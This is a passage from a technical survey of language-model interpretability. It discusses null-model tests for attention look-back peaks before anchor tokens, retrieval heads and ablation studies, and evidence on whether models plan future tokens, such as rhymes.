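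The same calculation gives a peak at the same token for 34 percent of anchors. A peak can come one token later only if the anchor ends a phrase, and 9 percent of anchors have such a peak. For 304 anchors, that gives 91 with an earlier peak, 103 with one at the same token and 28 with a later one, close to the published counts of 92, 103 and 29. Look-back peaks make up 18.4 percent of the tokens in this example, so uniform shuffling also gives the right baseline, 36.8 percent.

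The rates were chosen to fit the counts, so the agreement is no evidence that real traces look like this. But it does show that the counts, including the order, are compatible with a text in which looking back and the anchor are connected only by their positions in the phrase. The sign test therefore establishes an order but not its cause.

Testing other languages could help separate the explanations. In Japanese, the small grammatical words mostly follow the nouns they belong to. If English word order causes the asymmetry, it should shrink or reverse when the model reasons in Japanese. If the model looks back to prepare a key token, the look-back should still come before the token.

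### Shuffling within classes of tokens

A stricter test keeps the grammar and shuffles only what remains:

1. Sort the tokens of each response into classes by word class, such as number, noun, verb or punctuation, and by place in the phrase and sentence.
2. Reassign the anchors at random to tokens of the same class in the same response. Every class keeps its number of anchors, and the look-back peaks stay where they are.
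3. Count how many anchors now have a look-back peak one token earlier, and separately how many have one at the same token.
4. Repeat this, say, 10,000 times. If *R* of the *N* shuffled versions have at least as many matches as the original, the *p*-value is (*R* + 1)/(*N* + 1).

In the example with 100 tokens, this test correctly finds no more matches than expected by chance. The expected number of matches in a class is its number of anchors times its number of look-back peaks, divided by its number of tokens. This gives 6 × 8/10 = 4.8 for openers and 9 × 9/90 = 0.9 for the other tokens, for a total of 5.7, the same as the number that actually occur.

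Jeck and Niebur use the same formula for short intervals of time instead of classes of tokens. They divide a spike train into fixed intervals, keep the number of spikes in each, and treat every arrangement within an interval as equally likely. *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling* (2011) formally states this procedure, known as interval jitter. Jeck and Niebur show that a simple count of coincidences can be tested without simulation. The number of coincidences in each interval follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement, and combining the intervals gives an exact *p*-value.

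The strict test also loses little power. In the example, the standard deviation is 1.1 matches for one response and about 9 matches, or 0.9 percentage points, for 70 such responses with 1,050 anchors in total. An additional link that raised the share of matches by 3 points would be easy to detect.

Interval jitter alone would not be enough for reasoning traces. In neural recordings, shared changes in firing rate are usually slow and the coordination of interest is fast, so an interval of, say, 20 milliseconds can separate them. Intervals of 20 tokens would likewise control for slow trends, such as the growing density of anchors toward the final answer. But opening words and content words alternate from one token to the next, on the same scale as the supposed link. Shuffling within 20 tokens destroys both patterns, so a significant result could come from either. Holding the grammar constant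 also requires sorting tokens into classes.

The classes must come from the text alone. Jeck and Niebur stress that the intervals must be fixed without reference to the spikes. If each spike is moved randomly around its original time, the original data will stand out even when the null hypothesis is true, because only the original data has every spike at the center of its range. Defining phrase openings by jumps in WAAD would be a similar mistake, since the classes would then already contain the look-back peaks.

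Stella, Bouss and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations*, compared six ways of producing artificial spike trains and found a less obvious error in a common one, uniform dithering. This method moves every spike by a small random amount. The analysis then divides time into bins of a few milliseconds and counts two spikes in one bin as a single spike. Dithering pushes more spikes into shared bins, so the artificial data end up with fewer spikes and fewer coincidences than the original, which makes the original look significant when it isn't.

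Shuffling the WAAD values, rather than the positions of the peaks, would similarly change the number of peaks in a reasoning trace. If a peak is any value higher than both its neighbors, a third of all tokens in a random sequence become peaks, because each of three neighboring values is equally likely to be the highest. The baseline would rise to 67 percent, and the observed 52.53 percent would seem to be below chance. Li and colleagues avoid this by moving the anchors without changing their number.

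How narrow to make the classes is a judgment call. If they are broad, grammar could still explain part of the overlap. If they are very narrow, most contain a single token, which leaves nothing to shuffle. One option is to collect many occurrences of the same wording, such as "So, [name] has", from different responses and shuffle which following token goes with which occurrence. The grammar is the same in every occurrence, so if look-back distance at "has" still predicts whether the next token becomes an anchor, phrase structure cannot be the reason.

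### Shifting whole responses

Shuffling individual anchors also destroys their spacing. Anchors and look-back peaks each recur at fairly regular intervals, and two such series can line up for long stretches by accident. This affects how much the number of matches varies by chance, which a significance test must account for.

Circular shifts preserve the spacing. They treat the response as a ring, so that an anchor pushed past the last token reappears at the first. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* describes a version for data from several recording sessions, which carries over to reasoning traces with little change:

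1. For each response, choose a random number of tokens, from 1 to one less than its length.
2. Move all anchors in that response forward by this number and leave the look-back peaks in place.
3. Count the matches in all responses together.
4. Repeat with new random shifts, 10,000 times in the dopamine study, and compare the original count with the resulting distribution.

Such methods are known to be necessary when signals change slowly. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* warns that standard tests treat all samples as independent and can therefore find significant "nonsense correlations" between unrelated signals. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, random shuffling failed to remove spurious correlations over long timescales, so the analysis used circular shifts instead. The paper cautions that these shifts may be too conservative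 when slow changes are part of what researchers want to study.

Shifting joins the end of a solution to its beginning, which creates an artificial break in the series. *Tablet-Camera Iris Landmarks and EEG/PPG-Derived Arousal Indices During Naturalistic Reading* discusses this problem and calls its null distribution approximate for this reason. It also excludes small shifts because they leave the two series nearly aligned. For reasoning traces, excluding shifts shorter than a phrase or two would serve the same purpose.

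More importantly, circular shifts do not correct for phrase structure. Across all possible shifts, each anchor lands on every position once, so the average number of matches is the same as with uniform shuffling. In the example with 100 tokens, the average is again about 17 percent, and the 38 percent produced by phrase openers would still look like a link between peaks and key tokens. A convincing analysis needs both circular shifts, to correct the estimate of how much the count varies by chance, and classes of tokens, to correct its expected value.

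### Whole problems and fixed thresholds

Any remaining link also needs a margin of error that allows for differences between problems. To estimate it, researchers can draw 70 problems at random from the 70, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They then recompute the difference between the number of matches observed and the number expected from the classes. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results give a confidence interval. They draw whole problems because drawing individual anchors would treat 38 observations from one solution as if they came from 38 solutions.

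Li and colleagues leave the definition of a peak open, and it matters more for this small remainder than for the headline figure. They also had to choose the share of heads in each group, the window *W* and the number of tokens by which the anchor may follow. If researchers tried 20 independent combinations of such choices, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64 percent. Real combinations overlap, which lowers this figure but does not eliminate the risk.

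Correcting for many tests can make it impossible to find a significant result. Jeck and Niebur give the example of testing 201 time lags with 1,000 simulated spike trains. The smallest possible *p*-value is 1/1,001, which becomes 0.201 when multiplied by the 201 tests, too high to be significant. Fixing one lag beforehand avoids the problem. The timing rule already specifies which lag to test, because it places the look-back peak exactly one token before the anchor.

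The remaining thresholds could be chosen on 20 problems and then applied unchanged to 50 others. Researchers who choose a test after seeing the results should at least say so. For example, the study of reading with tablet cameras describes its circular-shift test as a correction added during revision, not a preregistered choice.

### Forecasting the next anchor

The most direct test of whether attention reveals key tokens in advance is to use it to predict them. This is harder than counting coincidences, because a look-back peak can't be identified until the next token exists. A peak at position *t* means that WAAD is higher there than at both neighbors, and the model computes WAAD at *t* + 1 only after picking token *t* + 1.

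This also affects the coincidence figures. A look-back peak one token before an anchor requires WAAD to be lower at the anchor, so part of the "advance" signal comes from the anchor itself. For example, WAAD can be lower at a content word because the model can rely on the small word just before it. A proper forecast may use WAAD at *t* and its rise from *t* − 1, but no later values.

At each position *t*, the forecast would work as follows:

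1. The outcome to predict is whether token *t* + 1 will turn out to be an anchor, which the finished response shows.
2. A baseline model receives everything else that an observer could know after token *t*: the entropy of the model's choice for *t* + 1, whether token *t* is punctuation, its word class, and its position in the sentence and the response.
3. A second model receives the same information plus WAAD at *t* and the rise from *t* − 1.
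4. Both models learn from some of the problems and make predictions for the others.
5. The improvement of the second model over the baseline measures what looking back adds.

A suitable score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen position before an anchor gets a higher forecast than a position chosen at random from the rest. Random guessing scores 0.5. A small improvement over 0.5 could be real but of little use for monitoring a model.

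The published counts suggest that look-back peaks will only modestly improve predictions of whether the next token is an anchor. In the seven example responses, 84 of the 304 look-back peaks, or 28 percent, have an anchor at the next token. Anchors make up between 16 and 22 percent of all tokens, depending on which density of look-back peaks is right. A look-back peak would therefore raise the chance that the next token is an anchor by roughly 5 to 12 points. Entropy, punctuation and position could account for some or all of that increase.

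Forecasting models can also do well for uninteresting reasons. Researchers have long studied this problem in probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, which give each word type a random label that the probe can only memorize. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe does almost as well on random labels, its success on the real ones reveals little about the hidden states.

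*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this design. In a control task, "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, although in real text it can be either. The best strategy is then to memorize each word's label, so the missing information is not the only difference between the control and the real task.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that fits the forecasting problem better. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a reasoning trace will work when it replaces another hidden state. States from early in the trace work more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from the position. Another shuffles the real labels among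 states at the same position, so position no longer helps to tell them apart. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

The equivalent test for look-back peaks is to shuffle the WAAD values among tokens of the same class and position, then retrain the second forecasting model. Shuffling preserves whatever WAAD reveals about grammar and position but removes any information about the particular token. If the forecasts are just as good with the shuffled values, looking back contributed nothing specific to the coming anchor. If the real values produce better forecasts on new problems, that supports premise 2 in a way that uniform shuffling cannot. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for WAAD and FAI, although it needs only the attention matrices and token probabilities that Li and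 colleagues already compute.

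## Retrieval from the context just before a key item is written

The best evidence for premise 3, that what the model retrieves helps determine the key token, comes from tasks in which the model must copy something from a long text. In these tasks, researchers know which earlier passage the model needs at each step, so they can check whether the model attends to it in time and what happens when they interfere with that attention.

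### How retrieval heads were found

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the needle-in-a-haystack test in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a short passage (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. One needle was a tip for people in San Francisco, to have a sandwich in Dolores Park.

They then looked for heads that copy. A head copies a token if the position with its largest weight lies in the needle and holds the same token that the model writes next. If *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and *g*<sub>h</sub> is the set of tokens that head *h* copies, the head's retrieval score is

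$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. The attention weights come from the row that produces the token, so under the timing rule they are early enough to affect which token the model writes.

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score exceeded 0.1. Only about 3 to 6 percent of the heads qualified, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) found that retrieval is concentrated in a few heads of Llama-3.1-8B but more spread out in Olmo-3-7B.

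Switching off the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5 percent of all heads, lowered every model's needle score to below 50, while switching off random heads lowered it much less. With fewer retrieval heads off, a model might still mention the sandwich from the needle but leave out the park. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, the usual attention sink.

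Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and two other datasets. When the model answered directly, switching off retrieval heads or random heads made little difference. When it reasoned step by step, switching off retrieval heads lowered its scores considerably, and the model overlooked facts stated in the question. They attribute this to the need to refer back to earlier information at each step. On GSM8K, part of the contrast could arise because a model that gets most problems wrong without written steps has little accuracy to lose.

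Such tests need to include switching off random heads for comparison. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), switching off the retrieval heads of a model that reads both text and images lowered its score on questions about long documents from 48.2 to 5.7 percent. Switching off random heads also lowered the score, but only to 32.2 percent.

### Retrieval by meaning

The exact-copying criterion can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it, as Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*. In the jewel problem, a head might retrieve Raymond's 40 jewels so that the model can write "20". The criterion would not count this as retrieval, because 40 and 20 are different tokens.

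They therefore score heads by how much attention the question gives to the relevant passages. If *q* is the set of question tokens and *D*\* is the set of tokens in those passages, the score for one question is

$$\text{QRscore}_h = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in D^*} \alpha^{(h)}_{i,j}$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this score were also among the top 32 by copying. Two random sets of 32 from the model's 1,024 heads would share one head on average, so the two criteria are related but select mostly different heads. Switching off the heads chosen by the new score made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Switching off those chosen by copying had a much smaller effect, even though Wu and colleagues' method uses needle tests to choose them.

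QRscore measures attention before the answer begins. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed the same kind of heads while the model was writing. The researchers had Qwen3-8B trace a path through a long list of connections, where each node on the path led to exactly one other. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90 percent to about 20 percent. Yet for most steps, the correct next connection was still among the 5 percent that received the most attention from these heads.

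A model can therefore attend to the right item and still write the wrong one. This may be because the total weight on the correct connection fell sharply as the list grew. The 5 percent threshold is also loose, since 50 connections would meet it in a list of 1,000. When Ye and colleagues made all heads attend more to the tokens these heads favored, results on two long-text benchmarks improved by up to 25 percent in relative terms, which suggests that these heads attend to useful content.

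In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) identified the copying heads separately for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about 13 heads copied at each step, but 238 copied at least once. The researchers had the model compute a token, then switched off the heads that had just copied and had it compute the same token again. This harmed retrieval much more than switching off a similar number of the usual retrieval heads or random heads.

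They also report that the model's final hidden state correlates strongly with the copying scores of its heads, at 0.966 for the same step, 0.931 for the next and 0.915 for the one after. They take this as a sign of "an internal planning mechanism". A simpler explanation is that copying continues for many tokens. The needles were long random identifiers, so a model copying one will usually still be copying it two tokens later, and a hidden state that represented only the current activity could also correlate with later scores. The figures are also the highest correlations that any weighted combination of the two sets of variables can reach, and they did not test by intervention whether the model uses this information.

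### Listing records scattered through a long text

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, studied retrieval inside reasoning traces. They inserted records such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86" at random places in essays by Paul Graham. They then asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to count the records in texts of about 10,000 tokens.

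When the models answered immediately, some heads spread their attention over many records at once, and the counts were unreliable. With reasoning switched on, the models typically listed the records one by one and then gave the total. Let *q*<sub>k</sub> be the token just before the model names record *k* in its list, and *S*<sub>k</sub> the tokens of that record in the original text. The targeted retrieval score of head *h* is

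$$T_h(q_k, S_k) = \sum_{s \in S_k} \alpha^{(h)}_{q_k,s}$$

This is the share of the head's attention that goes to the record the model is about to list. In Qwen's numbered lists, *q*<sub>k</sub> is the marker before the city name, and in Gemma's it is the end of the previous item. Both models compute this attention row before they pick the city.

Shan and colleagues use one Qwen head as an illustration. Just before the model listed the third, fourth and fifth of ten records, the record it was about to list received 92, 89 and 90 percent of the head's attention to records. An even split would give each record 10 percent. The reported percentages count only attention to the records. If the head put 0.30 of its total attention on the ten records, including 0.27 on the next one, that record's share would be 90 percent, but *T*<sub>h</sub> would be only 0.27. All three percentages come from a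 single text, which the researchers chose partly because its trace was complete.

### Switching off the heads

To test whether the models depend on this attention, Shan and colleagues chose the heads using one set of texts and switched them off on another. They selected 128 of Qwen's 1,152 heads and 6 of the 56 Gemma heads that can attend to the whole text. They switched the heads off starting at the token before the last item and kept them off until the end of the response.

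With the heads off, failures on the next item rose by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 6.7 points for random heads from the same layers. The final count failed in every case, an increase of 100 points in both models, compared with 36.7 and 56.7 points for random heads. The next-item result is more informative because the final count also reflects whatever else went wrong while the heads remained off.

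*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) says that such an experiment should remove a head's output before the layer mixes the heads together, compare the result with matched heads on data not used to select the head, and use a continuous measure with room to change. Shan and colleagues meet the first two conditions, but they score each item only as right or wrong. Qwen got all ten items right with its heads intact, so moderate drops in the probability of the right city could go unnoticed.

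This may partly explain why Qwen still named the next record correctly in at least nine of ten cases with 64 heads off, and began to fail only with 128 off. In Gemma, switching off a single head left only one of ten items correct. When Shan and colleagues switched off some of Qwen's heads, others in later layers attended more to the next record and may have compensated for the loss.

This test used only ten items per model, so six failures are compatible with a true failure rate of about 31 to 83 percent. Two further tasks used more items and a fresh selection of heads. In one, the models had to find the record at a given place in the sequence. In the other, they counted only the records about cities or only those about flowers. The table gives the share of next items that were still correct.

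| Task | Model | Items | Selected heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting all records | Qwen3-8B | 10 | 40% | 90% |
| Counting all records | Gemma-4-E4B | 10 | 0% | 73.3% |
| Finding one record by its place | Qwen3-8B | 83 | 10.9% | 98.1% |
| Finding one record by its place | Gemma-4-E4B | 94 | 44.7% | 87.9% |
| Counting one category | Qwen3-8B | 79 | 16.5% | 91.3% |
| Counting one category | Gemma-4-E4B | 90 | 17.6% | 53.6% |

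With the larger samples, the effect is hard to attribute to chance. The heads are clearly needed, but switching off a whole head removes everything it does, including any attention to the list written so far. Shan and colleagues found more direct evidence of where the content comes from in a small transformer they trained from scratch on a similar task. Erasing the hidden states of the target characters in its input lowered its accuracy on the next item from 96 to 21 percent, while erasing the latest item in its own list lowered it only to 79 percent.

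### Making the model skip a record

A model that lists records in order also has to keep track of its place in the list. Shan and colleagues looked for this information in the hidden states of items already listed, which they call counter states. They used unnumbered lists so the model could not simply read its progress from the text.

After the model listed the fifth item, for example, the researchers replaced that item's hidden states at one layer with those of the sixth and let the model continue. It would normally list the sixth item next, but if it uses these states to track its place in the list, it should skip to the seventh. Over ten lists per model and three places in each list, Qwen skipped ahead in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers reinserted an item's own states as a control, Qwen skipped ahead in 0 trials and Gemma in 2.

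After skipping, the models mostly carried on in order without any further change. The next item was correct in all 24 of Qwen's successful trials and 20 of Gemma's 21. A version with plain bullet lists and reasoning switched off gave almost the same results, with 25 successful skips for Qwen and 21 for Gemma.

Moving the states in the other direction made the models repeat the record they had just listed, in 29 of 30 trials for Qwen and 22 of 30 for Gemma. Gemma then usually continued in order, but Qwen did so in only 5 of 29 cases. Writing the same record twice may prompt Qwen to check its list or start again, but Shan and colleagues did not test this.

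The word "counter" may be too strong. The replaced states cover the whole item, so they carry the name of the city as well as any count. A model could find the seventh record by looking for what comes after the sixth city in the text, without representing the number six. Either way, the hidden states of the finished item influence which record the model looks up next. They already contain the information that determines the lookup, and attention shows the result.

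For lists like these, premise 3 has good support. Attention reaches the next record before the model names it, and the model usually fails without the heads involved. But attention is only one item ahead. A patched model also gets later items right, but this doesn't show that attention at item 5 already reaches record 7, because each finished item could trigger the next lookup. Because the records have a fixed order, anyone with the text and the list so far could also name the next one without looking at attention.

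The result also provides little evidence about look-back peaks, because the records are often thousands of tokens back and the heads that retrieve them are probably mostly in the long-range group, which WAAD leaves out.

### Copied and computed items

Attention can point to the next item only if that item is already in the text. In "So, Siobhan has 25 - 2 = 23 jewels", the 25 is copied from an earlier step. The 23 is new, so no attention weight can point to it in advance. At best, attention reveals the 25 and the 2 that the model uses to calculate it.

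This matters for anchor tokens because Li and colleagues find that they typically hold intermediate results. Later text tends to return to the place where a result first appears, just after the model computed it. A later copy of the 25 may depend on a retrieval head that attends to the anchor. This retrieval happens after the model has written the anchor, so it does not show how the model produced it.

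Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, examined where Llama-3-8B computes the sum of two numbers of up to three digits when it must write that sum as a single token. Yan replaced hidden states in one addition with those from another, layer by layer. Up to layer 16, replacing the state at the last position never produced the other sum, while replacing the states at all earlier positions nearly always did. From layer 17 on, the pattern reversed.

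Switching off attention in all the layers above this boundary hardly affected accuracy, but switching it off from slightly lower reduced accuracy to almost zero. So attention first brings the needed information to the last position, where the remaining layers can finish the sum without attention. *All for One* (2025) reports the same pattern in several models. A few middle layers transfer information to the last token, and the calculation happens there afterward. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) likewise attributes the transfer to attention in layers 12 to 19, and the calculation to the feedforward networks.

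Researchers can find and change a computed value in the hidden state just before the model writes it. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B two-step problems in which it first writes a value *b* and then uses *b* to get *a*. One token before *b*, Merin replaced the part of the hidden state that represents *b* with the same part from another problem. The model then wrote the other problem's *b* in 61 percent of cases, but never when Merin replaced a random part. Merin calls this result close to guaranteed because *b* was the next token anyway.

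Earlier in the text, copies of the inputs can be mistaken for the computed value. At the end of the equation that defines *b*, six tokens before the model writes the value of *b*, changing the representation of a copied input digit changed the written value in 96 percent of cases. A classifier that seems to detect *b* in an early hidden state may therefore be detecting only the digits that determine it. Similarly, a large attention weight on both operands shows that the model has access to them but does not show that it has combined them.

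### Interventions on word problems

Retrieval heads may also matter less in ordinary reasoning than in tests of recall. *PeekKV* (2026) reports that other heads are also among the most important on tasks other than recall. Studies of word problems have generally selected heads by their effects rather than by whether they copy.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) uses the problems most similar to those of Li and colleagues. It tests the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B on GSM8K problems with the names and numbers changed. When the model answered without written steps, layer 40 was the first layer where a classifier could read the problem's numbers from the position before the answer, with 77 percent accuracy. A classifier could not yet read the answer at that layer, but could do so with 93 percent accuracy by layer 80.

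They then swapped the attention output at that position between two versions of a problem with different numbers. At layer 40, this produced 32 percent of the effect needed to switch to the other version's answer, and right after that layer it had no effect. As in simple addition, attention brings in the operands first, and the model computes the result later.

In a second experiment, on the start of a new step, Qu and Gomes added an irrelevant clause to each problem and looked for the first sentence in the model's reasoning that used a number from that clause. At the token just before that sentence, where the model predicts the sentence's first word, they measured how much each head's attention to the clause raised or lowered the probability of that word.

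This selected 297 heads in layers 23 to 36. On problems the model normally solves, switching off all of them lowered accuracy from 100 to 2 percent, while switching off the same number of random heads lowered it to 98 percent. Two annotators who did not know which heads were off examined samples of the errors. Wrong or missing operations accounted for 91 percent of the sampled errors with the selected heads off and 10 percent with the random heads off.

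However, the random heads came from outside layers 23 to 36, so other heads within those layers might be just as important. The selected heads were also disabled throughout the response, so the result doesn't show that the model needed their attention at the start of that sentence. Qu and Gomes call this stage "operation planning", meaning that the model works out the operations, not that it represents a later word ahead of time.

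In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) studied a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on simple word problems. They copied the outputs of attention heads from a run with written reasoning into a run without it, and selected the heads that moved the answer most toward that of the first run. Switching off these heads lowered accuracy with written reasoning from 65.6 percent to zero, while switching off random heads lowered it to 37.5 percent. This shows that the model depends on the selected heads, but doesn't establish that they retrieve the next number.

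The method of removal also matters. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) replaced the outputs of heads with their average over other texts instead of with zero. This lowered the score on mathematical problems from about 60 to about 50, whether the heads were linked to reasoning or belonged to a comparison group. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of finding a suitable average for problems that differ so much in length, content and stage of reasoning.

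GSM8K traces would allow a more specific test, because they contain both copied and computed numbers. Researchers could calculate the targeted retrieval score from the token before each number, using the number's earlier occurrence as the target if it was copied and the operands if it was computed. They could then switch off the highest-scoring heads for that one token and measure how far the probability of the correct number falls, compared with switching off other heads in the same layers. They could repeat this with the short-range heads behind WAAD, at look-back peaks and at similar tokens without one, to test whether those peaks contribute to the number that follows.

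## What counts as planning a token, and where it has been found

Premise 4 requires a model to represent a key token ahead of time and to use that representation in choosing the tokens before it. Researchers have looked for this mostly outside reasoning traces, in short tasks where the later token is easy to identify. The best evidence comes from rhyming couplets, where the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first.

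### Two conditions

A test for planning needs a way to find a particular token inside a hidden state. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder for this, a separate network that rewrites a vector from inside the model as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to a recognizable concept, such as rabbits or sorting.

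Suppose the model has processed position *t*, is choosing a token *y*<sub>n</sub>, and will write *y*<sub>m</sub> later, so that *m* > *n* > *t*. A feature at *t* is a plan for *y*<sub>m</sub> if it meets two conditions:

1. It encodes the future token. The matrix that normally turns the last hidden state into token scores, applied to the feature's direction, puts *y*<sub>m</sub> among the highest-scoring tokens.
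2. It influences what comes before that token. If researchers subtract a multiple of the direction from the hidden state at *t* and let the model continue, then *y*<sub>n</sub> changes, at least one token between *y*<sub>n</sub> and *y*<sub>m</sub> changes, and *y*<sub>m</sub> no longer appears.

A feature that encodes *y*<sub>m</sub> but matters only right before the model writes it suggests improvisation. Nainani and colleagues leave a case undecided if subtracting the feature makes the model write nonsense, or if *y*<sub>m</sub> already appears in the prompt, because the model may just be attending to it there.

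Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define the second condition more strictly. They call the effect of a token's representation on that later token forward planning, and its effect on the tokens before it backward planning. Backward planning requires the earlier words to lead up to the later one. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But this isn't backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was called.

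The stricter standard is useful because it is easy to change later tokens. Once *y*<sub>n</sub> is different, every later token has a different context, which may be enough to cause the other changes. In one of the coding tasks that Nainani and colleagues studied, the small model Gemma-2-2B has to sort a list of pairs by their second element. After "sorted(marks" it writes a comma and then an instruction that contains the index "1". When the researchers subtracted a feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and "1" never appeared.

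This is consistent with planning, since a model that isn't going to write an index doesn't need the comma before it. But the "1" would also have disappeared if the subtraction had made the comma less likely for some unrelated reason. Replacing the feature for "1" with one for "0" would be more informative, because a model that plans the index should then write the same comma followed by a different index.

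### Four test cases

The phrase "by the way" illustrates the boundary between next-token prediction and planning. After "by the", writing "way" is only next-token prediction. The definition of planning could only apply one token earlier, at "by", where the model might already represent "way" and write "the" for that reason. If so, removing "way" from the hidden state at "by" should change the next token, for example to "chance". If the model still writes "the", which often follows "by" anyway, the case resembles the one about Austin.

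"Therefore" before a result is harder to classify. In "Therefore, Siobhan has 23 jewels", the 23 is usually already in the text because the model has just calculated it, and Nainani and colleagues would leave the case undecided. If the model has not written the result yet, its hidden state may contain the result or only the numbers that determine it. Merin's experiments on two-step problems showed that these are easy to confuse. Even if the hidden state contains the result, the model would probably write "Therefore" whatever the result was. The second condition would be met only if the result affected the wording, for example if a negative number of jewels led the model to write "But that can't be right" instead.

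A "Wait" before a correction may reflect hesitation rather than planning. If the model is about equally likely to write "Wait" or "So", its token entropy is high, but that entropy measures uncertainty only about the next token. The model may also detect that something is wrong without identifying the error, and start searching for it only after writing "Wait". In the trace Du and colleagues describe, the model wrote twice that its work might contain an error and found one only the second time.

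"Wait" is part of a plan only if the hidden state before it contains the correction, such as the right number, and removing that number from the hidden state stops the model from writing "Wait". A probe that predicts "Wait" a few tokens early cannot show this, because the mistake is already in the text by then. The model could detect the mistake, making "Wait" predictable, without knowing the right number.

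The rhyme word is the best candidate of the four. It is a specific word that usually isn't in the text yet, it is several tokens away when the line begins, and only some lines lead up to it naturally.

### Useful later, on purpose or by accident

Hidden states can also help with later tokens without any planning. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, compare two explanations for why hidden states are useful for later tokens. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at position *t* that is of no use there but will help later. Under the breadcrumbs account, the model computes only what it needs at *t*, and the same information happens to help at later positions.

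Training normally uses the error in predicting a token to adjust the computation at every earlier position that contributed to the prediction, so the model can learn to pre-cache information for later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine blocked these adjustments in what they call myopic training, where each position learns only from its own prediction. The resulting loss in performance, the myopia gap, measures how much the model relies on pre-caching.

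On an artificial task that can only be solved by preparing in advance, the model learned to pre-cache. Myopic training also hurt performance on multiplication, according to a summary on the forum LessWrong, *distillation of do language models plan for future tokens*. On ordinary text, GPT-2 performed about as well with myopic training as without it, which favors the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap was not negligible in larger models, which Wu, Morris and Levine say plan for the future in a way that small ones cannot.

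Pre-caching is planning in a looser sense than the one in premise 4. A model that stored a running total at every period, to save work later, would be pre-caching without representing any particular future token. The counter states that track a model's place in a list may be useful in the same way. Conversely, a feature for "rabbit" that helps choose the first words of a line improves the prediction of those words, so even a myopically trained model could in principle learn it. The size of the myopia gap is therefore weak evidence about whether a model plans in the stricter sense.

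### The rhyme experiments on Claude

Most of this research started with a couplet in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

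When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, and they suit the new ending, since "like a starving habit" would make little sense. This result meets both conditions, including the stricter version of the second.

To find where the plan is, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", at one position of the prompt at a time. Only the intervention at the line break affected the final word. In a separate test on 25 randomly chosen poems, adding the features of another word made the line end with that word in 70 percent of cases.

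Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out two limits of these results. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems, which could mean that their tools missed some or that the model doesn't always plan. They also didn't report how strongly they amplified the features, and Jacopin found that this choice matters a lot in other models.

### Rhymes in open models

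Claude's weights and the tools for reading them are not public, so later studies used open models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final word from hidden states at different positions, then tested them on 200 more. The probes often identified the final word from the hidden state at the line break, on average eight tokens before the word appeared, and they did better there than at the first words of the new line. In the Gemma-3 family, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. Probes on the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models also did better at the line break.

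They then checked whether the models use this information. For a couplet whose first line ends in "fright", they took the hidden states from a run where that line ends in "fear" and inserted them at one position in every layer. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the other word.

| Model | States replaced at the last word of line one | States replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
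| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
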